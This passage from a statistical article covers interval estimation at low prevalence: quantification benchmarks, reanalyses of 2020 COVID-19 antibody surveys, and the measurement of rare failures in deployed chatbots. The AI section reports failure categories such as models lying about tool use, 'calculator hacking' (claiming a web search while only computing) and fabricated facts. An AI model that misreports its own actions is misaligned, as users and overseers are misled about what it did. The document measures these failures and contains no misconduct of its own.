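| LeQua, data from two quantification competitions | 2,500 | 77% to 81% | 6,000 samples of 250 cases per collection |

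With its default of eight bins, Precise Quantifier kept sufficient coverage and usually gave the narrowest intervals, particularly when the classifier was strong and the calibration set was large relative to the test sample. The main exceptions were two review collections with 250 calibration cases and test samples of 1,000, where the expectation-maximisation quantifier with bootstrap intervals was at least as precise. This method, which repeatedly re-estimates each case's probability under the current prevalence estimate, was second best overall. It had smaller errors than Precise Quantifier on the review and LeQua data, but it needs a classifier whose scores are accurate as probabilities.

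The choice of bins can reduce a model's coverage. When Igiraneza and colleagues shifted all the classifier's scores upwards without changing their order, equally spaced bins lost coverage but the default bins did not. Under the most extreme shifts, Ziegler and Czyż's yes-or-no model kept its coverage but became much less precise. In another experiment by Igiraneza and colleagues, using 16 or 32 bins instead of eight sometimes reduced coverage, especially with very weak or very strong classifiers. A company that adds narrow bins to isolate the highest scores should therefore check the coverage of its intervals.

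These averages don't show the coverage near zero. The smallest positive prevalence in the protocol is 1%, about 45 times the company's. A coverage rate of 90% estimated from ten test samples at one prevalence has a standard error of about 9.5 percentage points. If an interval method missed the true prevalence in all ten samples with no positives but had 90% coverage everywhere else, its average coverage would still be 89.1%.

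Such misses can happen when the true share is exactly zero. Precise Quantifier reports the central 90% of the posterior for the share of positives in the sample, so its interval includes zero only if the posterior gives at least 5% probability to a sample with no positives. In the running example, that probability was about 1%, so the interval would exclude zero.

Even the strongest simulated classifier is too weak for the company's problem. If it flags scores above 2.5, the mean for positives, it flags half of the positives and 0.6% of the negatives. At 22 failures per 100,000, it would produce about 56 false flags for every true one.

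Larger labelled benchmarks would not easily fill the gap. The biggest review pool has 25,000 test cases, half of them positive. One test sample resembling the company's would need 100,000 labelled conversations, about 22 of them failures, and estimating coverage to within a percentage point or two would take hundreds of such samples.

For prevalences this low, a company has to rely mostly on simulating its own design. It can use its actual sample sizes, choose true prevalences such as 0, 5, 22 and 100 per 100,000, and vary the false-positive rate over the range its calibration set allows. With 10,000 simulated data sets per combination, the standard error of the estimated coverage is about 0.2 percentage points. The company can also test the assumption of stable error rates by generating the calibration and deployment data with slightly different false-positive rates.

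## Antibody surveys at low prevalence

Several teams analysed the same counts from COVID-19 antibody surveys of the public in 2020, so their results show how much a prevalence estimate changes with the analysts' assumptions. Analysts cannot use the surveys to measure coverage, as they can with simulations, because nobody knew how many people had been infected. In some surveys the share of positive tests was close to the test's false-positive rate, and people used the results to argue publicly about how deadly the virus was.

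### Fifty positive tests in Santa Clara County

In *COVID-19 Antibody Seroprevalence in Santa Clara County, California* (2020), Bendavid, Mulaney and colleagues report antibody tests of 3,330 county residents on 3 and 4 April 2020. They recruited people through Facebook advertisements and took blood at drive-through sites. Fifty tests (1.5%) were positive.

The first version of their report adjusted the sample to match the county's mix of sex, ethnicity and zip code. As Gelman and Carpenter recount, it put the prevalence between 2.5% and 4.2%, which meant 50 to 85 infections for every confirmed case. Dividing the county's deaths by the implied number of infections gave a fatality rate of 0.12% to 0.2%. Earlier estimates from places with outbreaks were between 0.5% and 1%.

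The test's error rates were estimated from small calibration sets. The test was positive for 103 of 122 samples from infected people and 2 of 401 samples from uninfected people. Correcting for these error rates, without the demographic adjustment, gives an estimated prevalence of 1.2%. But an exact 95% interval for the false-positive rate runs from 0.06% to 1.8%, which includes 1.5%, the rate at which all 50 positives would be false. At that rate, 401 uninfected samples would give two or fewer false positives about 6% of the time.

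Gelman and Carpenter conclude that the original interval did not correctly account for uncertainty about specificity, partly because the team had misapplied the delta method. Johns Hopkins' review of the survey, *COVID-19 Antibody Seroprevalence in Santa Clara County, California*, accepted that prevalence was probably below 5% but judged that the data did not support the claim of 50 to 85 infections per confirmed case.

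### The revision and the pooled calibration data

Bendavid and colleagues released a second version on 27 April with far more calibration data. They pooled 3,324 samples from uninfected people, in 13 sets, and 157 samples from infected people, in three sets, which gave a specificity of 99.5% and a sensitivity of 82.8%. Using a bootstrap that also resampled the calibration data, they estimated a prevalence of 1.2% (95% interval 0.7% to 1.8%) before the demographic adjustment and 2.8% (1.3% to 4.7%) after it.

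In the pooled data, 16 of the 3,324 uninfected samples tested positive, or 0.48%. At that rate, a survey of 3,330 people would produce about 16 false positives, so about 34 of the 50 positives would be real. The interval excludes zero because 3,324 samples are enough to rule out a false-positive rate of 1.5%, provided that all 13 sets and the survey share the same rate.

The 13 sets do not appear to share a single specificity. In the counts Gelman and Vehtari list, seven sets, with 2,412 samples between them, had no false positives. Four of the smaller sets had 11 in 341 samples, or 3.2%, where a common rate of 0.48% would give one or two. Groups picked after looking at the counts can seem unusual by chance, but a formal analysis by Fithian, which Gelman and Carpenter summarise, also found the data incompatible with a constant specificity. When Fithian let specificity vary, the survey could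 not rule out a prevalence of zero.

Cai and colleagues, two of whom had also worked on the survey, argue for the higher specificity on the grounds that most of the supposed false positives were probably real infections. Some of the control samples came from people tested during the pandemic, and a negative swab test does not show that someone was never infected. Most of the remaining false positives came from unusual patients, such as people with extremely high levels of rheumatoid factor, who are rare in the general population. If so, the true specificity would be above 99.5%, and more of the 50 positives would be real. The argument is plausible, but it depends on judging individual control samples after their results were known. It also implies that the false-positive rate depends on whose blood is tested, which is the reason for doubting a pooled figure.

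### How much the error rates vary between studies

Gelman and Carpenter first used the joint model and uniform priors from earlier sections, with the calibration counts from the first version of the report. The shortest 95% interval for the prevalence was 0 to 1.8%. When Gelman and Vehtari reran the model, the interval began at 0.09% instead of 0. The difference probably comes from random variation in the sampler, since little of the posterior lies below 0.1%.

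They then fitted the hierarchical model described earlier to the revised data, with one σ for the variation in specificity between studies and another for sensitivity. They treated the survey itself as one more study, with its own unknown error rates.

Gelman and Carpenter gave each σ a prior shaped like the right half of a bell curve centred on zero. A larger scale for this curve allows more variation between studies. They began with a scale of 1, their usual weak choice, and then tried 0.3. With a σ of 0.3 and a typical sensitivity of about 83%, roughly two thirds of studies would have a sensitivity between 78% and 87%. The table gives the posterior medians and shortest 95% intervals.

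| Quantity | Prior scale 1 | Prior scale 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence, interval only | 0 to 16% | 0.1% to 2.1% |
| Specificity in the survey | 99.7% (98.7% to 100%) | 99.5% (98.7% to 99.9%) |
| Sensitivity in the survey | 80% (6.5% to 100%) | 82% (62% to 96%) |
| σ for specificity | 1.62 (0.82 to 2.61) | 0.72 (0.26 to 1.15) |
| σ for sensitivity | 0.87 (0.11 to 2.16) | 0.39 (0 to 0.73) |

A prevalence of 16% seems absurd when 1.5% of people tested positive. The test would have to have missed more than nine infections in ten, but the three sensitivity studies found sensitivities of 92%, 73% and 71%. Three studies provide little information about how much sensitivity varies, so under the weak prior σ can be large enough to allow a sensitivity below 10% in the survey. Gelman and Carpenter did not believe sensitivity was that low, so they changed the prior accordingly.

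The paper gives a median prevalence of 1.6% for both fits. That is hard to reconcile with the median error rates in the second column, which would give about 1.2%, so the intervals are safer to rely on than the medians.

The stronger prior is easier to defend for sensitivity than for specificity. Gelman and Carpenter say they had reason to expect specificity to vary little between experiments, but the 13 specificity studies raise σ to 0.72, and the prior gave σ less than a 2% chance of exceeding that value. They acknowledge that, with 13 studies, a weaker prior on this σ would have been workable.

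Gelman and Carpenter also varied the prior scales for sensitivity and specificity between 0.01 and 1. The median prevalence hardly changed, but the 90% interval did. Its upper end was barely constrained when the sensitivity scale was large, and they needed a scale of 0.5 or less to exclude extreme prevalences. Its lower end was fairly stable unless the specificity scale was artificially small, which amounts to assuming that every laboratory has nearly the same specificity.

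Gelman and Vehtari measure the same dependence by giving slightly more weight to one part of the model at a time and recording how far the posterior moves. In the hierarchical model with scale 1, giving more weight to the priors on the average error rates moved the posterior for prevalence about eight times as much as giving more weight to the survey result.

The results depend heavily on the priors, but Gelman and Carpenter argue that this is no reason to reject the analysis, because the dependence is there in any method and the only way to avoid it is to "sweep it under the rug". Pooling the calibration studies, as Bendavid and colleagues did, is the same as setting both σ's to zero, which is a much stronger assumption than either prior in the table. A frequentist who estimated the σ's from the data would still have only three sensitivity studies to use.

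### Exact intervals for the same counts

Cai and colleagues reanalysed the survey with the exact test-inversion method from the previous section. With the 371 uninfected samples available early on, three of which had tested positive, the interval was 0 to 2.06%. With all 3,324 uninfected samples, it was 0.68% to 1.87%, almost the same as the revised bootstrap interval. For the second calculation, they pooled the calibration data and ignored possible differences between the sets "for illustrative purpose", but report that other ways of combining the sets gave similar results.

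The unweighted results therefore depend much more on the calibration data and whether analysts pool them than on the choice between Bayesian and frequentist methods.

| Analysis | Samples from uninfected people | Error rates | 95% interval for prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gelman and Carpenter, simple model | 401 | The same everywhere | 0 to 1.8% |
| Cai and colleagues, exact | 371 | The same everywhere | 0 to 2.06% |
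| Bendavid and colleagues, bootstrap | 3,324 | The same everywhere | 0.7% to 1.8% |
| Cai and colleagues, exact | 3,324 | The same everywhere | 0.68% to 1.87% |
| Gelman and Carpenter, prior scale 0.3 | 3,324 in 13 sets | Vary a little | 0.1% to 2.1% |
| Gelman and Carpenter, prior scale 1 | 3,324 in 13 sets | May vary a lot | 0 to 16% |

Gelman had reached a similar view in a blog post, *Simple Bayesian analysis inference of coronavirus infection rate from the Stanford study* (2020). His interval there was 0.3% to 2.4%, and he attributed most of its extra width to the possibility that error rates differ between laboratories.

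The same exact method widened the intervals for several other surveys from 2020. Cai and colleagues applied it to four published studies that had found few infections and had tried to correct for test errors. The table shows some of the results in per cent.

| Survey | Corrected estimate | Simple bootstrap | Exact interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil, women | 0.41 | 0 to 1.30 | 0 to 1.15 |
| Faroe Islands | 0.59 | 0.19 to 1.10 | 0 to 1.26 |
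| Washington, men | 1.41 | 0.33 to 2.42 | 0.10 to 2.66 |
| Denmark | 1.87 | 1.13 to 2.48 | 0.78 to 2.55 |
| New York, men | 5.94 | 4.33 to 7.59 | 4.17 to 7.74 |

The choice of method hardly mattered in New York, where prevalence was several times higher. In the Faroe Islands, where the calibration set was small, the bootstrap interval excluded zero but the exact interval included it.

Cai and colleagues also suggest using a second, independent test to retest everyone who tests positive. If the second test also had a false-positive rate of 0.5%, the 16 or so false positives expected in Santa Clara would almost certainly all test negative on it. The two tests must produce false positives for different reasons, though, because an unusual antibody in someone's blood could cause a false positive on both.

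### Volunteers, weights and the fatality rate

The controversy was about prevalence in the whole county, but the unweighted intervals describe only the volunteers. The volunteers were 63% women and 8% Hispanic, while the county's residents were 50% women and 26% Hispanic. Weighting by sex, ethnicity and zip code more than doubled the estimate, from 1.2% to 2.8%. Gelman and Carpenter object that the weights were noisy and left out age. Adding age would have made 1,856 combinations of characteristics, and there were only 50 positive tests. They recommend a regression model for this adjustment, but the individual records were not available, so they could test their program only on simulated data. Their unweighted interval of 0.1% to 2.1% is therefore not directly comparable with the original weighted interval of 2.5% to 4.2%.

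People who suspected they had been infected may also have been more likely to answer the advertisement, and no weighting can correct for this. Bendavid and colleagues call it the study's main limitation.

The estimated fatality rate depends heavily on the prevalence estimate. Bendavid and colleagues divided 94 deaths by 54,000 estimated infections and got 0.17%. Their unweighted estimate of 23,000 infections would give 0.41%. Gelman and Carpenter's interval, if applied to the whole county of about 1.9 million people, would mean roughly 1,900 to 40,000 infections and a fatality rate of 0.2% to 5%.

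Outside information could narrow that range. The county had 956 confirmed cases on 1 April, so at least 0.05% of residents had been infected. Gelman and Carpenter likewise say that nobody thinks the true rate was zero. The deaths would narrow the range further, because at a fatality rate of 0.5% to 1%, 94 deaths correspond to a prevalence of about 0.5% to 1%. But with a prior based on that estimate, the survey would no longer be independent evidence about the fatality rate, which was the main reason for interest in the survey.

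*Predictive values, uncertainty, and interpretation of serology tests for the novel coronavirus* examined the probability that a person with a positive test had antibodies. For Santa Clara, the values for this probability covered nearly the whole range from 0 to 1.

### An estimate that fell as the model grew

In Melbourne, the difficulty came from the regression model that adjusted for demographics. Kuh and colleagues reanalysed a survey of 4,799 leftover blood samples from donors aged 20 to 69, collected in November and December 2020. The original investigators had taken about 1,600 samples each from postcodes with low, medium and high numbers of reported cases. Seventy-seven samples (1.6%) tested positive.

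The test had been positive for 97 of 102 samples from people with confirmed infections and negative for 797 of 800 donations from May 2019, before the pandemic. The corrected prevalence estimate is about 1.3%. An exact interval for the false-positive rate ends at 1.1%, which is below the share of survey samples that tested positive, so at least some of the 77 positives were real if the error rates were the same in the survey. This is stronger evidence of real infections than the first Santa Clara report had.

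Blood donors differ from other residents, so the original investigators used multilevel regression and poststratification, the method that Gelman and Carpenter recommend. A logistic regression gives each group, such as a postcode or age group, its own adjustment to the log-odds of infection. The adjustments for a characteristic share a normal distribution whose spread the model estimates, which pulls groups with little data towards the average. The model then predicts the prevalence for each combination of characteristics and averages the predictions, weighted by the number of residents with each combination. The same calculation includes the joint model for test errors.

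The statisticians started with an empty model and added characteristics one at a time: three sampling groups, 102 postcodes, five bands of neighbourhood wealth, sex and five age groups. These make 117 categories for 77 positive tests. As the statisticians added more characteristics, the estimated prevalence fell further below the raw share of positives, towards zero.

An estimate should change if the donors are unrepresentative, so a fall alone does not show that the model is at fault. Kuh and colleagues therefore had the model estimate prevalence among the donors themselves, where there is no difference between sample and population to correct. That estimate fell in the same way, so the fault was in the model. The true prevalence in Melbourne is unknown, so the survey data could not show which estimate was closest to it. To find out, Kuh and colleagues simulated populations with a known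 prevalence.

### Three simulation experiments

Kuh and colleagues simulated populations of 500,000 people with five characteristics, each usually divided into 20 groups. In most simulations the true prevalence was 1%, and they drew 100 samples of 400 or 4,000 people for each setting.

Experiment I assumed a perfect test and looked for rare-events bias, the tendency of logistic regression to give estimates that are too low when there are few positives. In a model with no characteristics, maximum likelihood tended to underestimate the prevalence in very small samples, most of which contain no positives, while the Bayesian model, with a weak default prior, overestimated it. With 4,000 people and a prevalence of 1%, close to the Melbourne survey, neither bias appeared. Adding characteristics made the regression's intercept too low, but the other coefficients compensated, so the overall estimate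 stayed about right. Refitting the Melbourne data without the part of the model that handles test error also removed the decline.

In Experiment II, Kuh and colleagues added an imperfect test, fixing sensitivity at 100% and specificity at 98%, 99%, 99.5% or 100%. When they gave the model the true specificity, it recovered the prevalence well in samples of 4,000, however many characteristics it included. The estimates were lower than the share of positive tests because the model correctly removed false positives.

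The decline returned when the model estimated specificity from a calibration set. The estimated prevalence was too low, and each added characteristic lowered it a little more. The bias was worst when the calibration set was small, and when the true specificity was close to 100%. The simulated calibration sets ranged from 400 to 8,000 uninfected people, so the Melbourne survey's set of 800 was towards the small end.

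The results at exactly 100% specificity deserve less weight. The prior for specificity was Beta(TN, FP), where TN and FP are the numbers of true negatives and false positives in the calibration set. With no false positives, this is not a valid distribution. Yahoo's default prior would have the same problem after a clean sample.

Experiment III added a linear effect of neighbourhood wealth and a separate effect of sex, both of which the original Melbourne model had included without a shared distribution to restrain them. These terms increased the bias with 800 calibration samples but had no effect with larger calibration sets. When Kuh and colleagues removed them from the model of the Melbourne data, the estimated decline was smaller.

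### How weak priors combine into a strong one

Kuh and colleagues settled on feedback between the two halves of the model as the explanation. Each coefficient has a weak prior, but together these priors imply a specific prior on the overall prevalence, which changes as characteristics are added to the model. This implied prior was roughly uniform with no characteristics, but with all five it favoured values in the middle of the range over those near 0 or 1.

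The shift comes from averaging risks that vary on the log-odds scale. Suppose a typical resident's risk is 1% and the log-odds vary between residents with a standard deviation of 2. High-risk residents then raise the overall prevalence to about 4.4%. A model that allows wide variation between many groups therefore implies higher average prevalences than its intercept alone would suggest, even though no single prior looks informative.

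In the posteriors for the Melbourne data, the estimated share of positive tests and the estimated sensitivity stayed the same as Kuh and colleagues added characteristics. The estimated specificity fell, although the 800 calibration samples had not changed. With the number of positives fixed, a lower specificity implies that more of them are false.

| Specificity | Expected false positives among 4,799 | Corrected prevalence |
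|---|---|---|
| 99.6% (797 of 800) | 18 | 1.3% |
| 99.2% | 38 | 0.85% |
| 99.0% | 48 | 0.64% |

These figures are calculated from the survey's counts, and the lower specificities are illustrative. The calibration set does little to prevent such a drift. At a specificity of 99.2%, a set of 800 would still contain three or fewer false positives about 12% of the time.

This account explains how a lower specificity reduces the prevalence, but not why the specificity should fall, since a prior that favours middling prevalences would seem to push the estimate up. One possible reason is that, under a model with wide variation between groups, real infections should cluster in some groups while false positives are spread evenly. Positives scattered across 102 postcodes would then look more like test errors. The simulations are consistent with this, because the simulated risks barely varied. Even in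 what the paper calls a strong relationship, the combined effect of all five characteristics had a standard deviation of only about 0.2 on the log-odds scale. However, Kuh and colleagues did not test this idea, and they say they cannot name a single source for the decline.

They recommend building such a model one layer at a time and checking at each step that the results change as expected. Comparing the estimate with the raw share of positives is a useful first check but not a final test, because a model that corrects for false positives should give a lower figure. When a change is hard to explain, the analyst should simulate data with a known prevalence, fit the same sequence of models and see whether the same change appears. For the longer term, they suggest developing priors that act on all the coefficients together, so that adding a characteristic does not change what the model assumes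 about the overall prevalence.

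## Measuring rare failures of deployed AI models

The antibody surveys estimated prevalences of around 1%, or 1,000 per 100,000, using a test that its makers had tried on samples of known status. Failures of a commercial chatbot are rarer, and a language model is used to detect them. OpenAI's figures for one of its models range from 2 to 322 per 100,000 replies, depending on the kind of failure. Bayesian methods appear in this field mostly as small adjustments, such as adding half a count to keep an estimated rate above zero. Neither OpenAI nor the two research groups whose corrections for AI judges are described below report a posterior interval for the failure rate.

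### Forecasting failure rates before release

Companies usually learn a model's failure rate after release, when the failures have already reached users. Williams and colleagues estimate it beforehand by simulating the deployment. They take a random sample of real conversations with the previous model, cut each one off after a user's message and have the unreleased model write the next reply. A grader, which is another language model instructed to recognise one kind of failure, checks each reply. The share it flags is the forecast failure rate. After release, the same graders check the new model's real replies, which shows how accurate the forecast was.

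The data consist of about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, about 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 with each of three earlier models. The team tracks 20 kinds of failure. Eleven are disallowed content, such as harassment or help for extremists, and nine concern the model's conduct, such as inventing search results. The sample leaves out business customers, temporary chats and conversations with attached files, so the rates don't cover them.

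The table shows some of the results for GPT-5.4, in flagged replies per 100,000. The team finalized these forecasts after the model's release but before any team member had looked at the production data.

| Kind of failure | GPT-5.2 after release | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 after release | Forecast off by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0 |
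| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.5 |
| Self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 | 1.5 |

Across 60 such comparisons for three models, forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the later rate. When a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between one model and the next, the simulation predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. OpenAI's standard safety test, which uses prompts that had provoked failures before, covers nine of the categories. In those nine, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of 13 such changes, and the standard test predicted 7.

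The forecasts did not clearly beat the simplest alternative, which is to assume that the new model will fail as often as the old one. The simulation did better in 11 of 20 categories for GPT-5.4, but slightly worse on the average score that the team had chosen in advance. For K flags among N replies and a forecast p, that score is

−[K·log p + (N − K)·log(1 − p)] / N.

For a given ratio of forecast to outcome, the extra penalty compared with a perfect forecast is roughly proportional to the failure rate. A forecast that is off by a factor of two therefore adds about 70 times as much penalty for fabricated facts as for extremism. The average depends mostly on a few common kinds of failure, so it gives little information about how well the simulation forecasts the rarest ones.

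### The forecast that missed by a factor of 21

Calculator hacking is OpenAI's name for when a model uses the browser tool to do arithmetic but behaves as if it had searched the web. The forecast rate for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 per 100,000, and the rate after release was 35.2 per 100,000.

Chance cannot explain a gap of that size. If the team generated one reply for each of the 200,000 or so GPT-5.2 conversations, a rate of 1.7 per 100,000 corresponds to about three flags. With a Jeffreys prior, the central 95% credible interval would run from 0.4 to 4.0 per 100,000. Even if calculated correctly, that interval would have been badly wrong, because it accounts only for sampling error and is valid only if simulated replies fail as often as real ones. The study's error bars have the same limitation, and they extend only one standard error each way.

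Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 regenerate replies in its own production conversations to find the cause of the errors. A faithful simulation would have reproduced the production rate, but for the worst forecasts this one didn't. They attribute most of the large errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, and calculate that without those differences the largest miss would have been about 2.5. They have since replaced the sampling software they suspect was the main cause.

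Tools are a harder problem because their responses may depend on files or websites that have since changed. For OpenAI's internal coding agents, the team had a second language model imitate the tools' responses, with access to the original transcript, the code as it stood at the time and a database of past responses. Another model, asked to tell the simulated continuation from the real one, was wrong 49.5% of the time, close to guessing, compared with 11.6% when the imitating model had none of these aids.

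A Bayesian forecast could include simulation error by giving the logarithm of the ratio between outcome and forecast its own distribution, with a spread estimated from earlier forecasts. The 60 comparisons would be a reasonable start. A normal distribution would be a bad choice because it would make large misses too improbable. If one standard deviation were a factor of two, a miss by a factor of 21 would be 4.4 standard deviations out and should occur less than once in 50,000 forecasts, but one occurred among the 60.

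### What the Jeffreys prior does for zero counts

A ratio of two rates is undefined if the denominator is zero. The team therefore replaces each share K/N with (K + ½)/(N + 1), the posterior mean under the Jeffreys prior. They prefer this prior to the uniform prior because it adds half as many imaginary cases.

The choice of prior affects the scores. If the simulation had produced no extremist replies in 200,000, the smoothed forecast would have been 0.25 per 100,000 under the Jeffreys prior and 0.5 under the uniform prior. The actual rate was 4.6 per 100,000, so the forecast would have been too low by a factor of 18 or 9, depending on the prior.

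Smoothing cannot recover differences between models when every count is zero, as the extremism category also shows. To get competing forecasts from the standard safety test, the team fitted a line for each category between the logarithms of the test's failure rate and the production rate for the three earlier models. All three had no failures in the extremism test, though all three gave extremist replies in production. When every count is zero, the smoothed rate is ½/(N + 1), which depends only on the number of prompts. The line therefore carried no information about how the models differed, but the procedure still returned a forecast of 0.1 per 100,000 for GPT-5.4. About a fifth of the simulation's net advantage over the standard test comes from this category.

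### Checking the detection threshold

Graders look only for failures that somebody has already described. OpenAI also runs an automated audit that searches replies for new kinds of misbehaviour. The team predicted in its registered plan that GPT-5.4 would show no new kinds at a prevalence of about 0.003% or more, and the audit of production conversations found none.

The threshold follows from four numbers. The sample has N = 700,000 replies, and the team assumes that the audit finds any new kind of misbehaviour that occurs in at least ten of them. It also assumes that there are at most ten new kinds, and accepts a 5% chance of missing any of them, which leaves 0.5% for each. The threshold is the smallest prevalence π for which

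P(fewer than 10 occurrences in N replies) ≤ 0.05/10 = 0.005.

The number of occurrences is very nearly a Poisson count with mean N·π, where N is the sample size and π is the prevalence. A Poisson count with mean 20.0 has a 0.5% probability of falling below ten, so for N = 700,000 the threshold prevalence is 20/700,000, or 2.86 per 100,000, which matches the published 0.00286%.

For comparison, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.43 per 100,000 for a sample of this size with no observed failures. Allowing for ten kinds of misbehaviour instead of one raises that to 0.76, and requiring ten occurrences instead of one accounts for the rest of the difference. The assumed number of kinds has little effect, since allowing for 100 would raise the threshold only to about 3.4 per 100,000.

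The assumption that the audit catches everything with ten occurrences matters far more, and the evidence for it is thin. In a retrospective test, the audit would have caught calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model in which it appeared. Williams and colleagues call this limited evidence, based on one relatively common behaviour. With one success in one attempt, the exact one-sided 95% lower limit on the detection probability is 5%, and the corresponding credible limit under a uniform prior is 22%. The threshold also applies only to new kinds of misbehaviour, so it does not limit how common the 20 known kinds are.

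### Flags and failures

The published rates count flags, and OpenAI does not correct them for grader error. To show how much that could matter, the next table corrects some of the GPT-5.4 rates using the flagged-rate equation, q = f + π·(Se − f). It assumes that every grader had a sensitivity of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 10 per 100,000 (a specificity of 99.99%).

| Kind of failure | Flagged per 100,000 | Corrected estimate per 100,000 |
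|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 322.3 | 347 |
| Calculator hacking | 35.2 | 28 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 6.6 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 11.4 | 1.6 |
| Extremism | 4.6 | −6.0 |

The correction barely changes the estimate for fabricated facts, but it removes most of the estimated violent wrongdoing and nearly all of the non-violent wrongdoing. The corrected estimate for extremism is negative, so this grader's false-positive rate, f, cannot be 10 per 100,000. A grader that flags failures more readily than non-failures has a flagged rate of at least f, so here f is at most about 4.6 per 100,000, allowing for sampling noise. Five of the 20 categories have flagged rates below 10, which rules out f = 10 in the same way. Low flagged rates are good evidence that a grader seldom raises false alarms, but they don't show how many of its few flags are correct. If f were 4.6, for example, all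 of the extremism flags would be false.

A joint model of prevalence and the grader's false positive rate would include the uncertainty about both in the reported interval. Suppose OpenAI had run the extremism grader on 10,000 replies known to be harmless and got no flags. With uniform priors, a sensitivity of 0.9 and a flagged rate of exactly 4.6 per 100,000, the posterior median prevalence would be about 2.9 per 100,000, with a central 95% interval of 0.2 to 5.0. The flagged rate alone limits prevalence to between 0 and 5.1, so the 10,000 harmless replies would add almost no information. With 300,000 harmless replies and no flags, the interval would narrow to between 3.7 and 5.1. Neither interval allows for chance variation in the number of flags.

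False-positive rates can be much higher when the task is harder. Another of the study's detectors used a GPT-5.2 model to classify transcripts as coming from real users or from tests. It misclassified 5.4% of production conversations as tests, often because a user was trying out a model's abilities or wanted help with schoolwork.

False flags can also make forecasts look more accurate than they are. Suppose the true failure rate is 2 per 100,000 in the simulation and 10 per 100,000 after release, so the forecast is too low by a factor of five. If the grader catches every failure but also has a false-positive rate of 10 per 100,000, the flagged rates are 12 and 20, and the forecast appears too low by a factor of only 1.7. Because the same graders produce both rates, close agreement supports the simulation but is not evidence that the graders are accurate. Having experts read a sample of the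 flags, as in the two-group design described earlier, would reveal the false alarms but not the failures that the graders missed.

### Confidence intervals for an AI judge

Lee and colleagues propose that anyone using a language model as a judge should report the corrected estimate with an interval. They use the frequentist Lang–Reiczigel interval described earlier.

They simulated a judge with sensitivity 0.9 and specificity 0.7, using 1,000 test cases and 100 calibration cases from each class. The true rates ran from 0 to 100% in steps of five points, with 10,000 repetitions for each. Coverage was close to 95% at every rate, including zero, but the intervals near zero are too wide to measure rare failures. With 30% false positives and 100 known non-failures, the standard error at a true rate of zero is about 8 percentage points, so the interval reaches roughly 16 points above the estimate.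 It would cover a prevalence of 22 per 100,000 about as often as it covers zero, and it could not distinguish either from 5%. A second test used the win rates of six chatbots in a public contest where users vote for the better of two answers. Coverage was 95% to 99%, with intervals 0.18 to 0.27 wide, but these win rates are far from zero.

Their comparison between judges and human labels has more to say about rare failures. Suppose a company can afford m human labels on randomly chosen cases. It can count the failures among them, which gives a variance of π(1 − π)/m. Or it can use the labels only to calibrate a judge, let the judge grade an unlimited number of cases and correct the result. The variance is then approximately

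[(1 − π)·f(1 − f) + π·Se(1 − Se)] / [m·(Se − f)²].

When the prevalence π and the false-positive rate f are both small, the classifier gives a more precise estimate than counting failures in a randomly labeled sample only if f is below about π·Se·(2Se − 1), where Se is the classifier's sensitivity. At a sensitivity of 0.9, that threshold is 0.72·π. For a prevalence of 22 per 100,000, the false-positive rate would have to be below 16 per 100,000, but the classifier in the running example has a rate of 100 per 100,000. If the company labels a random sample, it would get a more precise estimate by ignoring the classifier and counting the failures. A separate, easily obtained supply of known non-failures would change this.

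Judges have difficulty passing this test even at moderate rates, where it is easiest. Lee and colleagues evaluated seven current models on the chatbot contest, and none was accurate enough to improve on human labels alone, though the strongest came close. GPT-4.1-mini passed on an easier benchmark.

### Bounds on the judge's error rates

A company need not choose between counting its human labels and using them for calibration. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, put both kinds of evidence into one likelihood. Let n₁₁ and n₁₀ be the numbers of human-labelled failures that the judge flagged and missed, n₀₁ and n₀₀ the numbers of non-failures that it flagged and passed, and m₁ and m₀ the numbers of flags and passes among cases that no human has read. The log-likelihood is

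n₁₁·log(π·Se) + n₁₀·log(π·(1 − Se)) + n₀₁·log((1 − π)·f) + n₀₀·log((1 − π)·(1 − f)) + m₁·log q + m₀·log(1 − q).

This is the joint model from earlier, except that the human-labelled cases are a random sample, so the number of failures among them is also evidence about π. The method uses the single best-fitting combination of the three rates, with Se and f kept within set bounds, rather than averaging over a prior.

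The bounds resemble an informative prior that is flat inside a range and zero outside it, except that they add no outside knowledge. They are 75% credible intervals, calculated with uniform priors from the same human labels that appear in the likelihood. The method therefore uses that evidence twice, which Shen and colleagues concede their theory doesn't cover. A 75% interval also excludes the true value about a quarter of the time, and the method's estimate then cannot reach it. The bounds do reduce variance when labels are scarce.

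Theory confirms that when failures are rare, the bound on the false-positive rate needs the most care. At 22 failures per 100,000, a small error in the false-positive rate affects the prevalence estimate about 4,500 times as much as an equal error in sensitivity.

Shen and colleagues tested the method on toxic comments and on unsafe replies from a small chatbot. Its mean squared error was up to about 9% lower than that of the alternatives, and a version that groups cases by the judge's confidence did up to about 30% better. The main simulations used failure rates between 40% and 60%. Another went down to 1%, with 10,000 cases labeled only by the judge, which was very accurate (99% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate). The next table gives the average estimate and the typical (root-mean-square) error over 1,000 runs. The last column, calculated for comparison, is the typical error from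 counting failures among the human labels.

| True rate | Human labels | Average estimate | Typical error, bounded method | Typical error, counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 49.9% | 1.3 points | 5.0 points |
| 2% | 100 | 2.1% | 1.2 points | 1.4 points |
| 2% | 25 | 1.6% | 5.5 points | 2.8 points |
| 1% | 100 | 1.8% | 7.7 points | 1.0 point |
| 1% | 25 | 2.0% | 12.1 points | 2.0 points |

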